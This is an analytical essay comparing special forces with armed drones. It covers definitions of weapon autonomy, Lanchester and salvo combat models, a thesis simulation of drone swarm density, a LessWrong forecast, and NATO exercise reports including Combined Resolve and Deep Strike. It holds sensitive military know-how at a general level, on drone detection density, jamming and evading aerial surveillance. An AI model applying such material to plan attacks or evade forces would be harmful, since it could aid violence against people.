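# Armed Drones Against Special Forces: Combat Evidence, Commercial Parts and Moral Objections

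## What armed drones, autonomy and special forces are

An armed drone is an uncrewed aircraft that carries a weapon or is itself a weapon. Special forces are small units whose members pass a demanding selection process and then train for raids, reconnaissance, hostage rescue and work with local forces. In the war between Russia and Ukraine, drones now carry out roughly 80 per cent of strike missions on both sides, according to *Defining Autonomy*, a 2026 paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington. Software is also taking over parts of the flying and targeting that pilots used to do. These changes raise the questions of whether the best-trained soldiers can still match such machines, how easily a group without a state's arsenal could assemble armed drones from commercially available goods, and whether it is wrong to let a machine choose whom to kill.

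In a hypothetical case, a twelve-person special forces team is moving on foot towards an enemy radar station. Several dozen small armed drones, run by a few operators some kilometres away, are searching for the team.

Whether the team can "match" the drones depends on the test. One test is survival, which the team could pass by sitting in a cellar until the drones' batteries run down, even with the radar still working. Another is completing the mission, for which armies have often accepted deaths. A third, much harder test is destroying the fleet, since the operators can send more drones. The fourth is whether drones could wreck the radar for the same money and with fewer lives lost. This comparison should also include the effort of getting people back. CSIS recounts that after the United States lost an F-15E over Iran on 2 April 2026, the rescue of its two-person crew involved 155 aircraft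 and hundreds of personnel, an effort nobody makes for a drone. A team can pass one of these tests and fail another, so any claim that soldiers beat drones, or the reverse, needs to specify the test.

The example also gives the fleet only "a few operators". According to CSIS, a typical Ukrainian or Russian strike takes three to six people to hit one target with one small drone. The roles are a pilot for each drone, someone watching the sensor and electronic warfare feeds, an engineer who prepares the payload and a commander who makes the decision. At that rate, flying three dozen drones at once would take 108 to 216 people, or somewhat fewer if crews shared engineers and commanders. A few operators would therefore have to send the drones a few at a time or use software that lets one person run many.

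### The machines

The most common small attack drone in Ukraine is the FPV (first-person-view) drone. Its pilot sees through a camera in the nose and usually flies it into the target, where it explodes. Bomber drones are larger, drop their munitions and return to be reloaded. A loitering munition circles over an area until its operator or software finds a target, then dives on it. Long-range one-way drones such as the Iranian-designed Shahed mostly fly to fixed coordinates, so they threaten cities and depots more than a patrol in a wood. Reconnaissance drones may be unarmed, but attackers depend on them to find targets. Reusable aircraft such as the American Reaper, which launches missiles from high altitude, are among the most expensive drones. Ground robots are uncrewed land vehicles, remotely driven or partly self-driving, that carry supplies, casualties and sometimes guns.

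A fleet is many drones used together. A swarm is a fleet whose drones coordinate with one another by software, though journalists often call any large number of drones a swarm.

### Who does what in an attack

Soldiers call the steps of an attack the kill chain. These are finding a possible target, identifying it, deciding to attack it, steering the weapon to it and setting the weapon off. Levels of autonomy differ in which of these steps the machine does instead of a person.

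| Level | Find | Identify | Decide | Steer | Strike |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remotely piloted | Person | Person | Person | Person | Person |
| Semi-autonomous | Either | Either | Person | Machine, for part or all of the flight | Either |
| Autonomous, with supervision | Machine | Machine | Machine, though a person can stop it | Machine | Machine |
| Autonomous, without supervision | Machine | Machine | Machine | Machine | Machine |

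Even in the bottom row a person chooses when and where to switch the weapon on.

Identifying targets is as hard for people as it is for machines. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) recalls leading a platoon of US Army Rangers, an elite raiding force, in a firefight in the Afghan mountains in August 2009. Radio intercepts indicated that the enemy was close, his snipers reported movement through their scopes, and his machine-gun team confirmed it. He authorised them to fire, but they fired on the wrong location, and two Rangers were hurt. Ramos thinks software that flagged contradictions between his sources might have changed the outcome. He still wants a person to make the decision, because a figure at a window in a war-torn street may be hanging out laundry or preparing to shoot. His account suggests that the task is hard, but it gives little reason to think that people do it well.

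### The American definitions

Most arguments about autonomous weapons start from the US Department of Defense's directive *DoDD 3000.09* (2023), first issued in 2012. It defines a weapon as autonomous if, "once activated," it "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". This includes operator-supervised weapons, which can begin an attack without permission but are designed to let a person stop it before the damage becomes unacceptable. Human Rights Watch (2023) noted that the revised text dropped the word "human" before "operator", but the change means little because the glossary still defines an operator as a person.

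A semi-autonomous weapon is intended to engage only the individual targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected. It may still search, track, identify, point out candidates to the operator, rank the chosen targets and time the shot. Terminal guidance, the onboard software that steers a drone through its last stretch to a target a person has picked, also belongs in this category, as do many fire-and-forget missiles. In the table above, only the "Decide" column separates semi-autonomous from autonomous weapons under the American definition.

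The Department of Defense lets an operator choose a specific target group, such as a particular formation of enemy tanks, but not a general class, such as every tank of a certain model. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, published in July 2026, describes a case that this rule doesn't clearly cover. A brigade sends a swarm of drones against a tank formation that reconnaissance spotted twenty minutes earlier, but the tanks have scattered for cover by the time the drones arrive. The department's directive leaves unclear whether the swarm may then hunt for them one by one. Foot soldiers scatter faster than tanks. "The twelve people in that farmhouse" looks like a specific target group, but once they have run into the trees, a drone searching the wood for soldiers is choosing its own targets in any ordinary sense of the word.

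The directive also does not require a person to approve each shot. Its standard is "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, which a commander can meet by assessing the surroundings and deploying a weapon that then operates on its own (Congressional Research Service, 2026). According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), US policy does not prohibit lethal autonomous weapons, despite news reports that it does. In June 2026 a presidential memorandum ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days.

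### Why the definition is still in dispute

Academics tend to speak of a human in, on or out of the decision "loop", but they don't all use these terms the same way. Just Security matches "in the loop" to the Pentagon's semi-autonomous weapons and "on the loop" to its operator-supervised ones. *Warfare* (2026), an encyclopedia entry, instead puts semi-autonomous weapons under "on the loop". Its example is a self-aiming rifle that times its own shots at a target a person has selected, which Just Security would class as "in the loop". The entry also describes a sentry gun that fires at anything moving in its sector. It says that adding an off switch would not put a human back on the loop, because the gun both selects and engages targets, and nobody could react as fast as it does.

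A drone's level of autonomy depends on its rules of use as well as its engineering. Anduril, an American arms company, makes a drone called the Altius that can run a whole mission unaided, and markets it with the operator "on the loop". But in a 2023 interview cited by Just Security, the company's chief executive said the operator makes the final call on every engagement. The same aircraft changes category when its owner changes the rules, and an observer who finds the wreckage may be unable to tell which rules applied.

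The deeper disagreement is over how broad a definition should be. Lundgren and Wood (2026), in *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a draft of 3 November, sort the rival definitions into two families. Under the "standard view", shared by the Pentagon, the Red Cross and Human Rights Watch, a weapon is autonomous if it can select and engage targets without human input at the time. Lundgren and Wood find this too broad because it covers landmines and missile interceptors that have existed for decades. Read literally, it also covers attack dogs, human soldiers, and a chatbot that picks out foreign civilians online and sends them propaganda. They also object that the word "can" excludes a broken weapon until someone repairs it.

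"Demanding" views add conditions. In 2017 the British defence ministry reserved the word "autonomous" for systems "capable of understanding higher-level intent and direction", which allowed it to declare that Britain had no fully autonomous weapons and did not intend to develop any. In 2022 Mariarosaria Taddeo and Alexander Blanchard proposed that an autonomous weapon is an artificial agent that can change its own internal states in pursuit of a goal, and perhaps also its rules for changing them. Lundgren and Wood object that a weapon which reprogrammed itself in the field could never pass the legal review that the law of war requires, so this definition would settle the question of legality in advance. They overstate this slightly, since Taddeo and Blanchard make the rewriting of rules optional, but they are right that the choice of definition can decide the legal question.

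Lundgren and Wood propose a deliberately minimal definition, to which lawyers, engineers or diplomats can add the terms they need for their purposes. It defines an autonomous weapon as a machine-based weapon that, if it works properly and once someone has activated it, can identify, select and engage targets without human input at the time. This avoids the problems with dogs and broken weapons, but it is otherwise as broad as the American wording, and people would presumably disagree about the added terms instead. In 2026, government experts meeting under the CCW, the UN convention on certain conventional weapons, agreed a definition of lethal autonomous weapons that resembles the American one but adds the condition that the weapon can engage a target in a way that results in loss of life. Lundgren and Wood reply that falling debris from an anti-missile system can also kill people.

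States also differ over the standard of human involvement. The Cove, the Australian Army's professional education site, compares "appropriate human oversight" in a British military publication, "appropriate levels of judgment and care" in NATO's principles, and "meaningful human control" in a joint statement by 42 states in September 2025. The last phrase is now the usual term for the idea that a person must understand and be able to control each use of force, but it has no agreed definition either.

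CSIS would widen the category to include software that gathers sensor feeds, picks targets and assigns drones to them. It argues that this software is itself a weapon system because the lethal choice may happen there, with the drone only carrying it out. This is a serious point for a fleet run by a few operators, because a definition applied to each drone separately could treat every drone as merely following instructions and miss the software that selected the targets.

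These differences affect factual claims. Just Security, relying on Ukrainian intelligence, describes Russia's V2U drone as reportedly able to complete an attack without an operator. CSIS says in one passage that nobody has fielded a drone with true end-to-end autonomy, and in another that Russia is already fielding fully autonomous systems.

### Jamming and the two answers to it

Most small drones depend on a radio link that carries video to the pilot and commands back. Jammers drown out that link, or the faint signals from navigation satellites, with radio noise. Hills, distance and the curve of the Earth can also cut the link, and without it most drones crash or drift off course. Some drones replace the radio link with a hair-thin optical fibre that unwinds behind them and is immune to radio jamming. The spool adds weight, the fibre can snag or snap, and every drone still needs its own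 pilot. Others use onboard guidance. In its limited form, the pilot marks a target and the software steers the drone through the last stretch, where jamming is often worst. In its full form, the drone navigates and searches alone. How much this raises the hit rate has to be measured. Only onboard guidance could let one person handle many drones, and it also moves a weapon down the rows of the table.

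### What special forces are for

The basic unit of the US Army's Special Forces is a detachment of twelve: two officers, senior sergeants for operations and intelligence, and pairs of specialists in weapons, engineering, medicine and communications. Americans use "Special Forces" only for these soldiers, and "special operations forces" for the wider group that includes Rangers, Navy SEALs and others. Elsewhere, "special forces" usually covers them all.

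Selection courses last from a few weeks to several months. Candidates march long distances with heavy loads, often alone, and navigate by map and compass. They sleep little and solve problems in groups while instructors watch to see who can still think clearly. Many fail or give up. Those who pass then train for months or years in shooting, demolitions, field medicine, survival and, in some units, foreign languages.

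All this is meant to produce a team that can arrive unseen, act by surprise and leave before a stronger enemy can respond. A thermal camera overhead is a serious threat to such a team, and selection does not reduce a soldier's body heat or vulnerability to shell fragments. It does produce people who maintain camouflage and radio discipline when exhausted and can improvise when a plan fails. Drones also cannot do some parts of the job, such as persuading a militia to fight or bringing a hostage out alive. Special forces carry their own drones and jammers, so treating the comparison as soldiers against machines is partly artificial.

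### The kinds of evidence

No public test settles the question. Mathematical models and simulations show how numbers, range and accuracy trade off, but their results depend on the hit rates their builders assume. Exercises put real troops against real drones, though without live warheads or the fear that goes with them. Armies' strike statistics cover far more attacks than any exercise could, but the people who compile them often have reasons to overcount. Accounts of single battles record what happened to actual units, though the public mostly sees footage that one side chose to release. Trade data show which parts are on open sale and where they go, but not whether the drones built from them worked. Philosophical arguments about the moral question rest on premises that a reader may reject, survey answers shift with the wording, and what governments declare about their weapons may differ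 from what they field.

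## What theory and simulation predict

The best-known theory of how a few soldiers beat many comes from William McRaven, an American naval officer who later commanded the 2011 raid that killed Osama bin Laden. He submitted it as a master's thesis at the Naval Postgraduate School in 1993, then turned it into a book, *Spec Ops*. It deals with raids on defended places such as forts, prison camps and anchored battleships, where the attacker normally needs superior numbers. McRaven uses the term "relative superiority" for when a smaller attacking force gains a decisive advantage over a larger or well-defended enemy. Raiders achieve it with a simple plan, secrecy, repeated rehearsal, surprise, speed and a clear purpose. The theory has guided a generation of special operators, according to the Irregular Warfare Initiative's *Building upon McRaven's Foundation*, though CNA (2020), an American research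 organisation, notes that it has also attracted criticism and rival theories.

McRaven's advantage is brief, and raiders have to hold it. They are usually at greatest risk just before they gain it, because defences get tougher as they get closer. Once they have it, they still have to complete the mission and often get out.

| Raid | When the raiders gained the advantage | What they still had to do |
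|---|---|---|
| Eben Emael, 1940: 69 Germans against a Belgian fort with 650 defenders | Within five minutes of the first contact | Hold on through another 24 hours of fighting |
| Saint-Nazaire, 1942: a British ship full of explosives against a German-held dry dock | Before any fighting, on reaching the outer harbour | Cover the last two miles and ram the dock |
| Gran Sasso, 1943: a German glider rescue of Benito Mussolini | Within four minutes of landing | Get him off the mountain and back to Rome |

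McRaven drew the theory from only eight famous raids, which can show how raiders win but not how often. He acknowledges that these raids had virtually unlimited resources and national-level intelligence. A team can also have relative superiority and still fail to complete its mission. McRaven counts the 1970 American raid on the Son Tay prison camp in North Vietnam as a model success, although the camp turned out to hold no prisoners.

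### Hours, minutes or seconds

Constant surveillance from the air threatens the theory at its weakest point, the approach. If a radar station's guards can see one kilometre, a team walking at three kilometres an hour is exposed for twenty minutes before it attacks. Drones patrolling out to fifteen kilometres extend that to five hours. The team must stay undetected all that time, but it cannot outrun an aircraft or rehearse for where the next drone will be. A team that reaches the target may still gain the advantage within minutes of attacking, but fewer teams will get that close.

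Benjamin Jensen, who directs the Futures Lab at CSIS, looks at raiders who bring the drones themselves. In CSIS's *Relative Superiority in the Drone Age*, written after Ukraine's Operation Spider's Web in June 2025, he argues that FPV drones "compress McRaven's window of relative superiority from hours to seconds". McRaven's own cases don't support "hours", since the glider troops needed four or five minutes and the British sailors had their advantage before the shooting started. "Seconds" is doubtful too, because it describes one drone's final dive better than a raid in which, by Jensen's account, the bombers burned "in a matter of minutes" after more than a year of preparation.

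The claim makes more sense if the window means the time raiders must hold their advantage. At Alexandria in 1941, an Italian frogman, freezing and alone, spent forty minutes dragging a sunken torpedo into place under a British battleship. A one-way drone doesn't require that endurance or need to be recovered, so a drone raid can end on impact. This can shorten the window, but not for a team that must bring out a hostage.

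### Why numbers count twice

McRaven explains how a small force can avoid a fair fight. What happens in a fair fight is the subject of equations that the British engineer Frederick Lanchester and the Russian officer M. Osipov worked out independently during the First World War. Let A be the number of soldiers and B the number of drones. Each soldier destroys *a* drones a minute, and each drone puts *b* soldiers out of action a minute. Then

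dA/dt = −bB and dB/dt = −aA.

Each side loses members at a rate set by the number of enemies still shooting. Dividing one equation by the other removes time, and integrating gives

a(A₀² − A²) = b(B₀² − B²),

where A₀ and B₀ are the starting numbers. In a fight to the finish, the soldiers win if aA₀² is larger than bB₀². This is Lanchester's square law. Skill enters once and numbers enter squared, because an extra fighter both adds fire and gives the enemy one more target to deal with.

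For twelve soldiers against fifty reusable armed drones, the squares of the two numbers are 144 and 2,500, so each soldier would have to be more than 17 times as effective as each drone for the soldiers to win. No selection course is likely to produce that margin. If the drones arrive in five separate groups of ten, the squares of the groups add up to only 500, and a margin of about 3.5 is enough. A fleet therefore loses most of the benefit of its size if its few operators can fly only a few drones at a time.

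The square law holds under narrow conditions. As *The Least Action-Augmented Lanchester Model* (2025) sets them out, the two forces are exposed to each other and every unit can target the enemy directly. Special forces train to avoid exactly that situation. If neither side can see individual targets and both fire into an area, losses also depend on how many targets the area contains:

dA/dt = −bAB and dB/dt = −aAB.

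The coefficients a and b now include the difficulty of finding a target. Integrating the equations gives a linear law: the soldiers win if aA₀ exceeds bB₀. The ratio a/b they need to beat fifty drones falls from 17 under the square law to about 4. *The Wiener Path Integral Interpretation of the 3:1 Combat Rule* (2025) applies the linear law to indirect fire and the square law to direct fire.

A hidden team that can see the drones might do better still, because only the drones have to search. But shooting at a drone tends to reveal the shooter's position, and then the square law applies again. Lanchester's equations are also deterministic, so the same starting numbers always produce the same winner. That is tolerable for armies of thousands but much less so for a team of twelve, because one lucky hit removes a twelfth of the force.

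### Drones as a salvo

Neither law fits most of the small attack drones in Ukraine well. An FPV drone is destroyed when it explodes, so it is closer to a missile than to a rifleman, who keeps shooting as long as he survives. In 1995 the American naval analyst Wayne Hughes published a model of missile battles between warships, and the same reasoning applies to these drones. The model calculates the damage from a salvo by subtracting the weapons the defender stops from the number fired, then multiplying the remainder by the damage each one does.

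The subtraction creates a threshold. A team that can stop twenty drones at once loses nobody to a wave of twenty, but if fifty attack together, thirty get through. The same fifty sent in five waves of ten would all fail if the team could recover between waves.

In a purely illustrative case, fifty one-way drones attack twelve soldiers. If 60 per cent arrive and half of those hit, the expected number of hits is 50 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 15. If concealment and jamming cut arrivals to 20 per cent, it falls to 50 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 5. Some soldiers would be hit more than once. If each hit lands on a soldier at random, fifteen hits would strike about nine of the twelve, and five would strike about four. In the second case the team barely survives, but eight unhurt soldiers carrying four wounded ones are unlikely to go on and destroy a radar station.

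The soldiers' marksmanship and the drones' explosives were the same in both cases. The results differed because of the share of drones that arrive, which is also the figure outsiders know least about. If only 20 per cent arrive, the attacker can bring the expected hits back to fifteen by sending 150 drones. This is realistic where drones are plentiful. Ukraine alone produced about 2.2 million in 2024, according to *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025).

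The average share of drones that arrive can also mislead, because jamming that works on one drone will often work on every drone of the same type. An average of 20 per cent may mean that nearly all get through in one attack out of five and almost none in the other four, in which case a commander who planned for the average would be wrong about every attack.

More elaborate simulations also produce thresholds. Clark, Mudrik and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling and Trade-offs in Multi-agent Autonomous Systems*, simulated one swarm attacking a valuable target while a second swarm tried to intercept it. They varied the numbers, weapon ranges and rates of fire, and found they could combine these into a single "effective swarm size". Swarms succeeded only above a certain effective size, with sharp break points that would have been hard to predict. In another of their simulations, targets scatter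 in random directions and a swarm has to reach every one, much as drones might chase a team running for cover. Unlike soldiers, however, the simulated targets hold a steady course and never hide. Clark and colleagues describe their scaling laws as properties of the models and leave the comparison with real hardware to separate research.

### A simulated base with 260 drones

The simulation closest to the question of soldiers against drones is *Defensive Swarm* (Padgett, 2017), a master's thesis by a US Air Force major, also at the Naval Postgraduate School. It put a remote outpost in the middle of a map 7.5 miles wide and sent up to fifty snipers, fifty mortar teams and ten drones against it. Between 20 and 300 small drones defended the outpost. All of them searched for attackers, and some also carried two grenades each. A central program divided the ground among the defending drones and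 sent the nearest ones to each sighting. The outpost's own troops did not help against attackers on the ground.

Padgett ran the model 78,580 times. Drones that wandered at random stopped 45 per cent of the attackers on average. Drones that each patrolled a sector stopped about 80 per cent if the armed ones were already in the air. When the armed drones had to wait on the runway until a threat appeared, the figure dropped to 44 per cent, so most of the benefit depended on a quick response.

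Padgett's main result is that a swarm can "deter" 95 per cent of attackers, meaning find and stop them before they fire, if each drone covers no more than 0.18 square miles (about half a square kilometre) and at least 40 per cent of the drones are armed. That comes to 5.62 drones per square mile, or 260 for the 46 square miles they patrolled. He did not model whether the swarm's presence might discourage attackers from coming at all.

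The density of drones mattered more than their ratio to attackers. A swarm of 220 stopped over 93 per cent of a hundred attackers, yet fifty drones might miss a single sniper. A rough calculation from Padgett's settings shows why. A drone searches a square a tenth of a mile wide every fifteen seconds, so in a swarm of 220 it sweeps its 0.18-square-mile share of the area in four and a half minutes. A sniper walking at four miles an hour takes about 45 minutes to get from the edge of the patrolled area to his firing position, so drones pass over him about ten times. Each pass has roughly a one-in-three chance of spotting him on open ground, which leaves him about a 2 per cent chance of escaping all ten. With fifty drones, he is passed over about twice and escapes detection nearly half the time.

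That arithmetic depends heavily on the one-in-three chance. The model sets it to zero whenever an undiscovered sniper is among trees, so a team with a wooded route all the way in would never be found. Real drones with thermal cameras might do better than Padgett's, which carry ordinary video. His attackers were also unsophisticated, and never shot at the drones or tried to mislead them. He recommends a "vigorous study" of counter-drone and infiltration tactics to improve the model, and a special forces team would presumably use both.

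Padgett's assumption about endurance is also weak. He let each drone fly for an hour, although the commercial model on which he based its performance lasts 28 minutes. He allowed six minutes to change a battery and rearm. With the real flight time, keeping 260 drones in the air would require about 56 more on the ground at any moment, even ignoring travel time, and a crew changing nine batteries a minute, which would be hard at a remote outpost. Padgett also never varied the size of the defended area, and he warns that his density figure may not apply in other circumstances.

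### A forecast of armies without soldiers

*Drone Wars Endgame*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, goes much further than these models. Its author imagines a fully autonomous force, built with current or near-term technology, that could take unlimited territory from a conventional army. Every unit flies. Small scouts find targets, other drones carry rifles or missiles, and larger ones bring ammunition and power. They communicate by laser, which is hard to jam, and most cost less than the missiles that could shoot them down. The post's only sentence on soldiers without armour says they are "no match" for such drones. If two such armies met, the author expects the dug-in side to have the advantage, but thinks the dangerous period would come before that, while states were still unsure how their forces compared.

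Commenters criticized nearly every part of this. One said that aircraft at 40,000 feet could destroy the supply drones and then wait for the other drones' batteries to run out. Another thought the war in Ukraine was a poor guide because both sides have weak air forces, and compared drawing lessons from it to watching two armies out of ammunition fight with bayonets and concluding that soldiers need swords. Others said that cheap jammers would spread to every vehicle, that smart mines would stop the advance, or that no existing software came close to coordinating such a force.

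*Drone Wars Endgame* describes a rifle-carrying drone that reaches 200 kilometres an hour in one second, so that bullets fired from a kilometre away would miss. That takes an acceleration of nearly six times gravity. The most concrete objection, made in a reply to the post, is that today's drones produce thrust of about twice their weight and need some of it to stay up. A drone with that thrust would take more than three seconds to reach the same speed, even without air resistance or the weight of a heavy rifle.

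In an update on 9 December 2025, the author conceded that rifle drones "haven't taken off yet", missile-launching drones look obsolete, glide bombs still work, and radar-directed guns might hold off drones after all. The author had also expected lasers and autonomy to defeat jamming, and was surprised by how many drones still trail optical fibre. The update also questions a central part of the forecast, asking "why not use a human?" if a processor good enough to replace the pilot stays expensive. But the author thinks armies have been slow to learn from Ukraine, and notes that FPV drones now destroy tanks without costly missiles.

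So far, cheap drones have fared better than full autonomy. According to *The Tragedy of Productivity*, no weapon at the end of 2025 could select, prioritise and chase different kinds of targets entirely by itself. The commenters were right about the rifle drone and about air power. Their expectation that jammers would soon make the cheapest drones much less useful has held up poorly, partly because of fibre-optic cables, which the author also failed to foresee.

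### Fear, deception, weather and learning

In Lanchester's equations, soldiers fight to the last, and in Padgett's model, attackers keep walking however many of them die. Real units usually stop long before that. Drones feel no fear, so leaving fear out probably overstates how well the soldiers would do, because two or three hits might pin down a team that still has nine or ten effective fighters in the equations. Special forces select for people who keep functioning under that kind of strain, but none of these models accounts for how much difference this makes.

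Ferguson, in *Ghost in the Machine*, argues more broadly that forecasts built around machines neglect the human motives that Thucydides named as causes of war: fear, honour and interest. He expects killing people to remain the aim even in a war of machines, because human suffering is what moves political will. He also lists failed or doubtful predictions, including a British analyst's claim in 2017 that the US military would have more combat robots than human soldiers by 2025. This is a fair warning against treating a simulated victory as a won war. It applies less to the fight at the radar station, where political will matters less than whether somebody spots the drones in time.

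The models leave out deception and weather. The salvo example assumes that every arriving drone aims at a real soldier. If the team had twelve decoys as convincing as its twelve people, the expected hits on soldiers would fall from fifteen to seven or eight. Deception can also favour the drones, for instance when a few noisy ones draw attention away from the rest. Fog, icing or strong wind can ground every small drone in an area at once, so a fleet that wins on average may be unavailable on the night the team chooses to move.

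Of the things these models omit, learning is the hardest to add. Lanchester's *a* and *b* stay fixed for the whole battle, and Padgett's attackers used the same tactics in the last run as in the first. In a real war, each side changes its methods as soon as the other finds an answer, so a hit rate measured in spring may be useless by autumn. *Drone Wars Endgame* acknowledges how hard such changes are to foresee, noting that Ukrainian fields littered with spent optical fibre "would have sounded crazy to predict".

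## What exercises and contests have shown

An American armoured brigade trained against Ukrainian drone crews at Combined Resolve, an exercise held from 9 April to 10 May 2026 at the US Army's Hohenfels range in Bavaria. The crews had learned their methods in combat and could change them overnight. About 3,500 US personnel took part, mostly from the 3rd Armored Brigade Combat Team of the 1st Cavalry Division, according to *Ukrainian drones outperform US forces in Germany exercise* (Gökmen, 2026). Ukraine's 412th Regiment of Unmanned Systems Forces, known as Nemesis, supported the troops playing the enemy. Neither army disclosed how many Ukrainians took part.

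The Wall Street Journal first reported this in August, and most other accounts summarise its report. According to Meduza's *WSJ* (2026), the Americans had the army's standard jamming and counter-drone equipment when they attacked positions that the mock enemy was defending. Reconnaissance drones immediately spotted the dust from their heavy vehicles, and bomber and FPV drones then attacked the vehicles. US officials told the Journal that the Ukrainians had "eliminated" the brigade.

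### What a scored kill means

Nobody fired live ammunition during Combined Resolve. TechRadar's *US get harsh wake up call* reports that an observer judged whether a drone had destroyed a vehicle, usually after the drone had hovered over it for long enough. Another summary of the Journal's report, *Ukrainian drones conditionally "destroyed" a US brigade during exercises in Germany*, says that approaching the vehicle could also count as destroying it.

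The Ukrainians scored kills so fast that the organisers had to send "destroyed" vehicles back in as fresh units to keep the exercise going. This made sense for training, because crews who sit out learn nothing. DVIDS, the US military's media service, describes Combined Resolve as the brigade's final training event after nine months in Poland, Lithuania and Estonia. But it also means that a brigade's worth of kills may include the same tank several times. None of these reports gives the number of kills or drone flights, so they can't be used to calculate a hit rate.

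A crew whose drone is hovering over a tank has completed most steps of an attack. It has found and identified the tank, got past any jamming and kept its video link alive. The observer then assumes that the drone would hit and destroy the tank, although one small warhead doesn't always stop a tank or kill its crew. The hovering drone corresponds to an arrival in the earlier salvo example, where only half of the arriving drones hit anything. Counting every arrival as a kill would therefore at least double the recorded losses.

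How closely hovering resembles a real attack depends on the drone. A bomber drone slows down or hovers to drop its munitions. An FPV drone dives, and its pilot has to hit a vehicle that may be moving, using a picture that often breaks up near the ground. Hovering is easier for the pilot but gives gunners more time to aim, so the scoring rule makes an FPV attack both easier to complete and easier to stop. The exercise cannot show which error is larger.

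### A company commander's account

In Task & Purpose's *My unit took on Ukraine’s ‘Nemesis’ drone hunters. Here’s what really happened*, Captain Allan Watson, who commanded a company of Bradley fighting vehicles in the exercise, disputes the Journal's description of a "drubbing". He recalls that Ukrainian drones were already overhead as his column passed through the only gate into the training area. His company lacked the counter-drone equipment he would have wanted. Within hours his soldiers had spread out, hidden their Bradleys under heavy trees and begun to study what they looked like from above. They also left the roads, where they expected Nemesis to be watching, and drove through steep wooded gullies.

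The company still lost tanks and Bradleys, though Watson doesn't say how many. He thinks armour remained worth having because it protected the crews and carried them over ground that would have slowed lighter units. He reports that the opposing force needed scouts and infiltrators on the ground to exploit the information when a drone identified his company. He also found that the drones' human operators were a weak point. When his soldiers manoeuvred against them, "the skies cleared up".

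That last observation matters for special forces because they train to find and raid small crews behind enemy lines. But it is one officer's impression, and he has an interest in how his company's performance looks. The Journal's anonymous officials may also have interests, such as winning money for drones.

A US Army representative told the Journal that over two weeks of repeated scenarios the American troops got better at dispersing, camouflaging their positions and using electronic warfare. But some of their later success may have come from no longer facing the Ukrainians, who changed sides halfway through. Watson says his company defended first, then attacked on the sixth day with Nemesis helping it. He also says the company adapted earlier, while Nemesis was still hunting it. That is better evidence of learning, but he gives no figures for losses before and after.

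### Other exercises with conventional troops

Ten Ukrainian drone operators also defeated two NATO battalions within hours at Hedgehog, an exercise in Estonia in May 2025, according to The Cipher Brief's *The Future of War Is Now*. The article is an opinion piece by a former Green Beret seeking support for his own drone-training programme, and it doesn't explain how the umpires scored the fight.

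RBC-Ukraine reports that troops in Sweden had to restart part of an exercise three times in May 2026. One Ukrainian operator described an assault scenario with up to twenty tanks. He said he had seen all of them from the air and that they were "easy targets".

Some US officers argue that drones dominate in Ukraine only because the front barely moves, and that a war of manoeuvre would bring back the tank. Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine’s drones crushed a US armored brigade in a war game* contrasts this with the view of Valerii Zaluzhnyi, Ukraine's former commander-in-chief, that drones are the reason the front barely moves. The reports from Hohenfels fit Zaluzhnyi's view better, because the attacking vehicles were moving and the dust they raised gave them away. But the training area measures only 14 by 27 kilometres and has a single entrance. A brigade in a real war would usually have more room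 to disperse and more than one way in.

Ukrainians advised American paratroopers at Saber Junction, a later exercise held in Germany in August and September 2026. The Army's chief technology officer said that about half of the paratroopers' engagements began with drone contact, according to ABC News' *Ukrainians embed with US forces during drills* (2026). After a separate exercise, Colonel Ryan Bell, who commands a brigade of the 101st Airborne Division, concluded that soldiers must assume the enemy can see them wherever they are. He estimated in the U.S. Army's *3rd Mobile Brigade Combat Team 101st Airborne Division Continuous Transformation media roundtable* that a brigade in sustained combat would need 1,000 to 1,500 drones a week.

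All these troops belonged to conventional units, and most of the reported kills were vehicles. Twelve people walking through a wood at night raise no dust and give off far less heat than a column of tanks.

### Special forces on foot

The nearest public equivalent to the radar-station raid is an exercise that US Army Special Forces (Green Berets) designed in late 2025. The first run, called Deep Strike, took place from 15 to 23 February 2026. A team of at least eight had to cross 150 kilometres of simulated enemy territory in winter, get past conventional troops and attack a target with a drone. They also had to avoid farmers, hikers, hunters and the police. They moved only at night and carried no weapons apart from the drone's munition, according to Soldier Systems' *Green Berets Avoid Drone Detection During New Training Scenario*, which reprints the command's press release.

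The team succeeded. The official photo caption in *Exercise Deep Strike* (Brennan, 2026) says it remained undetected while evading "opposing drones and conventional forces", before a live armour-piercing strike on 22 February. According to *Exercise Deep Strike II* (Nelson, 2026), a different team did the same that spring, also over 150 kilometres, and launched its strike on 2 May. Combined Resolve was still running at Hohenfels at the time.

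The two successes are encouraging, but both reports come from the command that ran the exercise. They omit how many drones were searching, whether those drones had thermal cameras, and how close any of them came to the team. Technicians and drone designers also helped prepare the aircraft during the February run, and a real team deep in enemy territory would not have their help.

In August, Polish special forces became the first troops from another NATO country to try what appears to be the same exercise. Their scenario began on 28 August, and two days later ABC News carried an Associated Press report from the range, *US coaches Polish forces in a drone-focused drill* (2026). American paratroopers would jump into Hohenfels and set up a front line. The Poles had to slip past them, travel about 100 kilometres north to Grafenwöhr and destroy a simulated target. Farms, villages, public and private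 cameras, and Amberg, a city of more than 40,000 people, lay along the way.

The soldiers wear civilian clothes for this journey. A senior enlisted soldier familiar with the scenario said they should blend in, but that this also meant not being seen by civilians. The disguise may fool a drone operator looking for uniforms and rifles. It also carries a legal risk that the exercise can't reproduce, because soldiers caught spying in civilian clothes can lose the right to be treated as prisoners of war.

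The exercise area covers about 1,100 square miles, which helps to explain how a team might get through. Padgett's simulated outpost needed 5.62 drones per square mile to stop 95 per cent of attackers. Covering the whole area at that density would take about 6,200 drones in the air at once, but the Army training unit in Germany says it has 1,900 altogether. A sensible defender would concentrate drones along the front line and around likely targets, where a team on foot also has the least choice of route.

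Deep Strike gives the soldiers an unusual role. Their main task is to carry a short-range weapon close enough to use, rather than to fight the enemy's drones or storm the target as McRaven's raiders did. This could spare them the most dangerous part of McRaven's approach. Militarnyi's *British Commandos Defeat Team from Ukraine in Drone Competition in Germany* (2026) reports that the Archer, an American FPV drone, can fly more than 19 kilometres, according to its manufacturer. The radar station's drones in the earlier example patrolled out to 15 kilometres, so a team with an Archer could in principle attack from outside that area, if the drone's radio link held.

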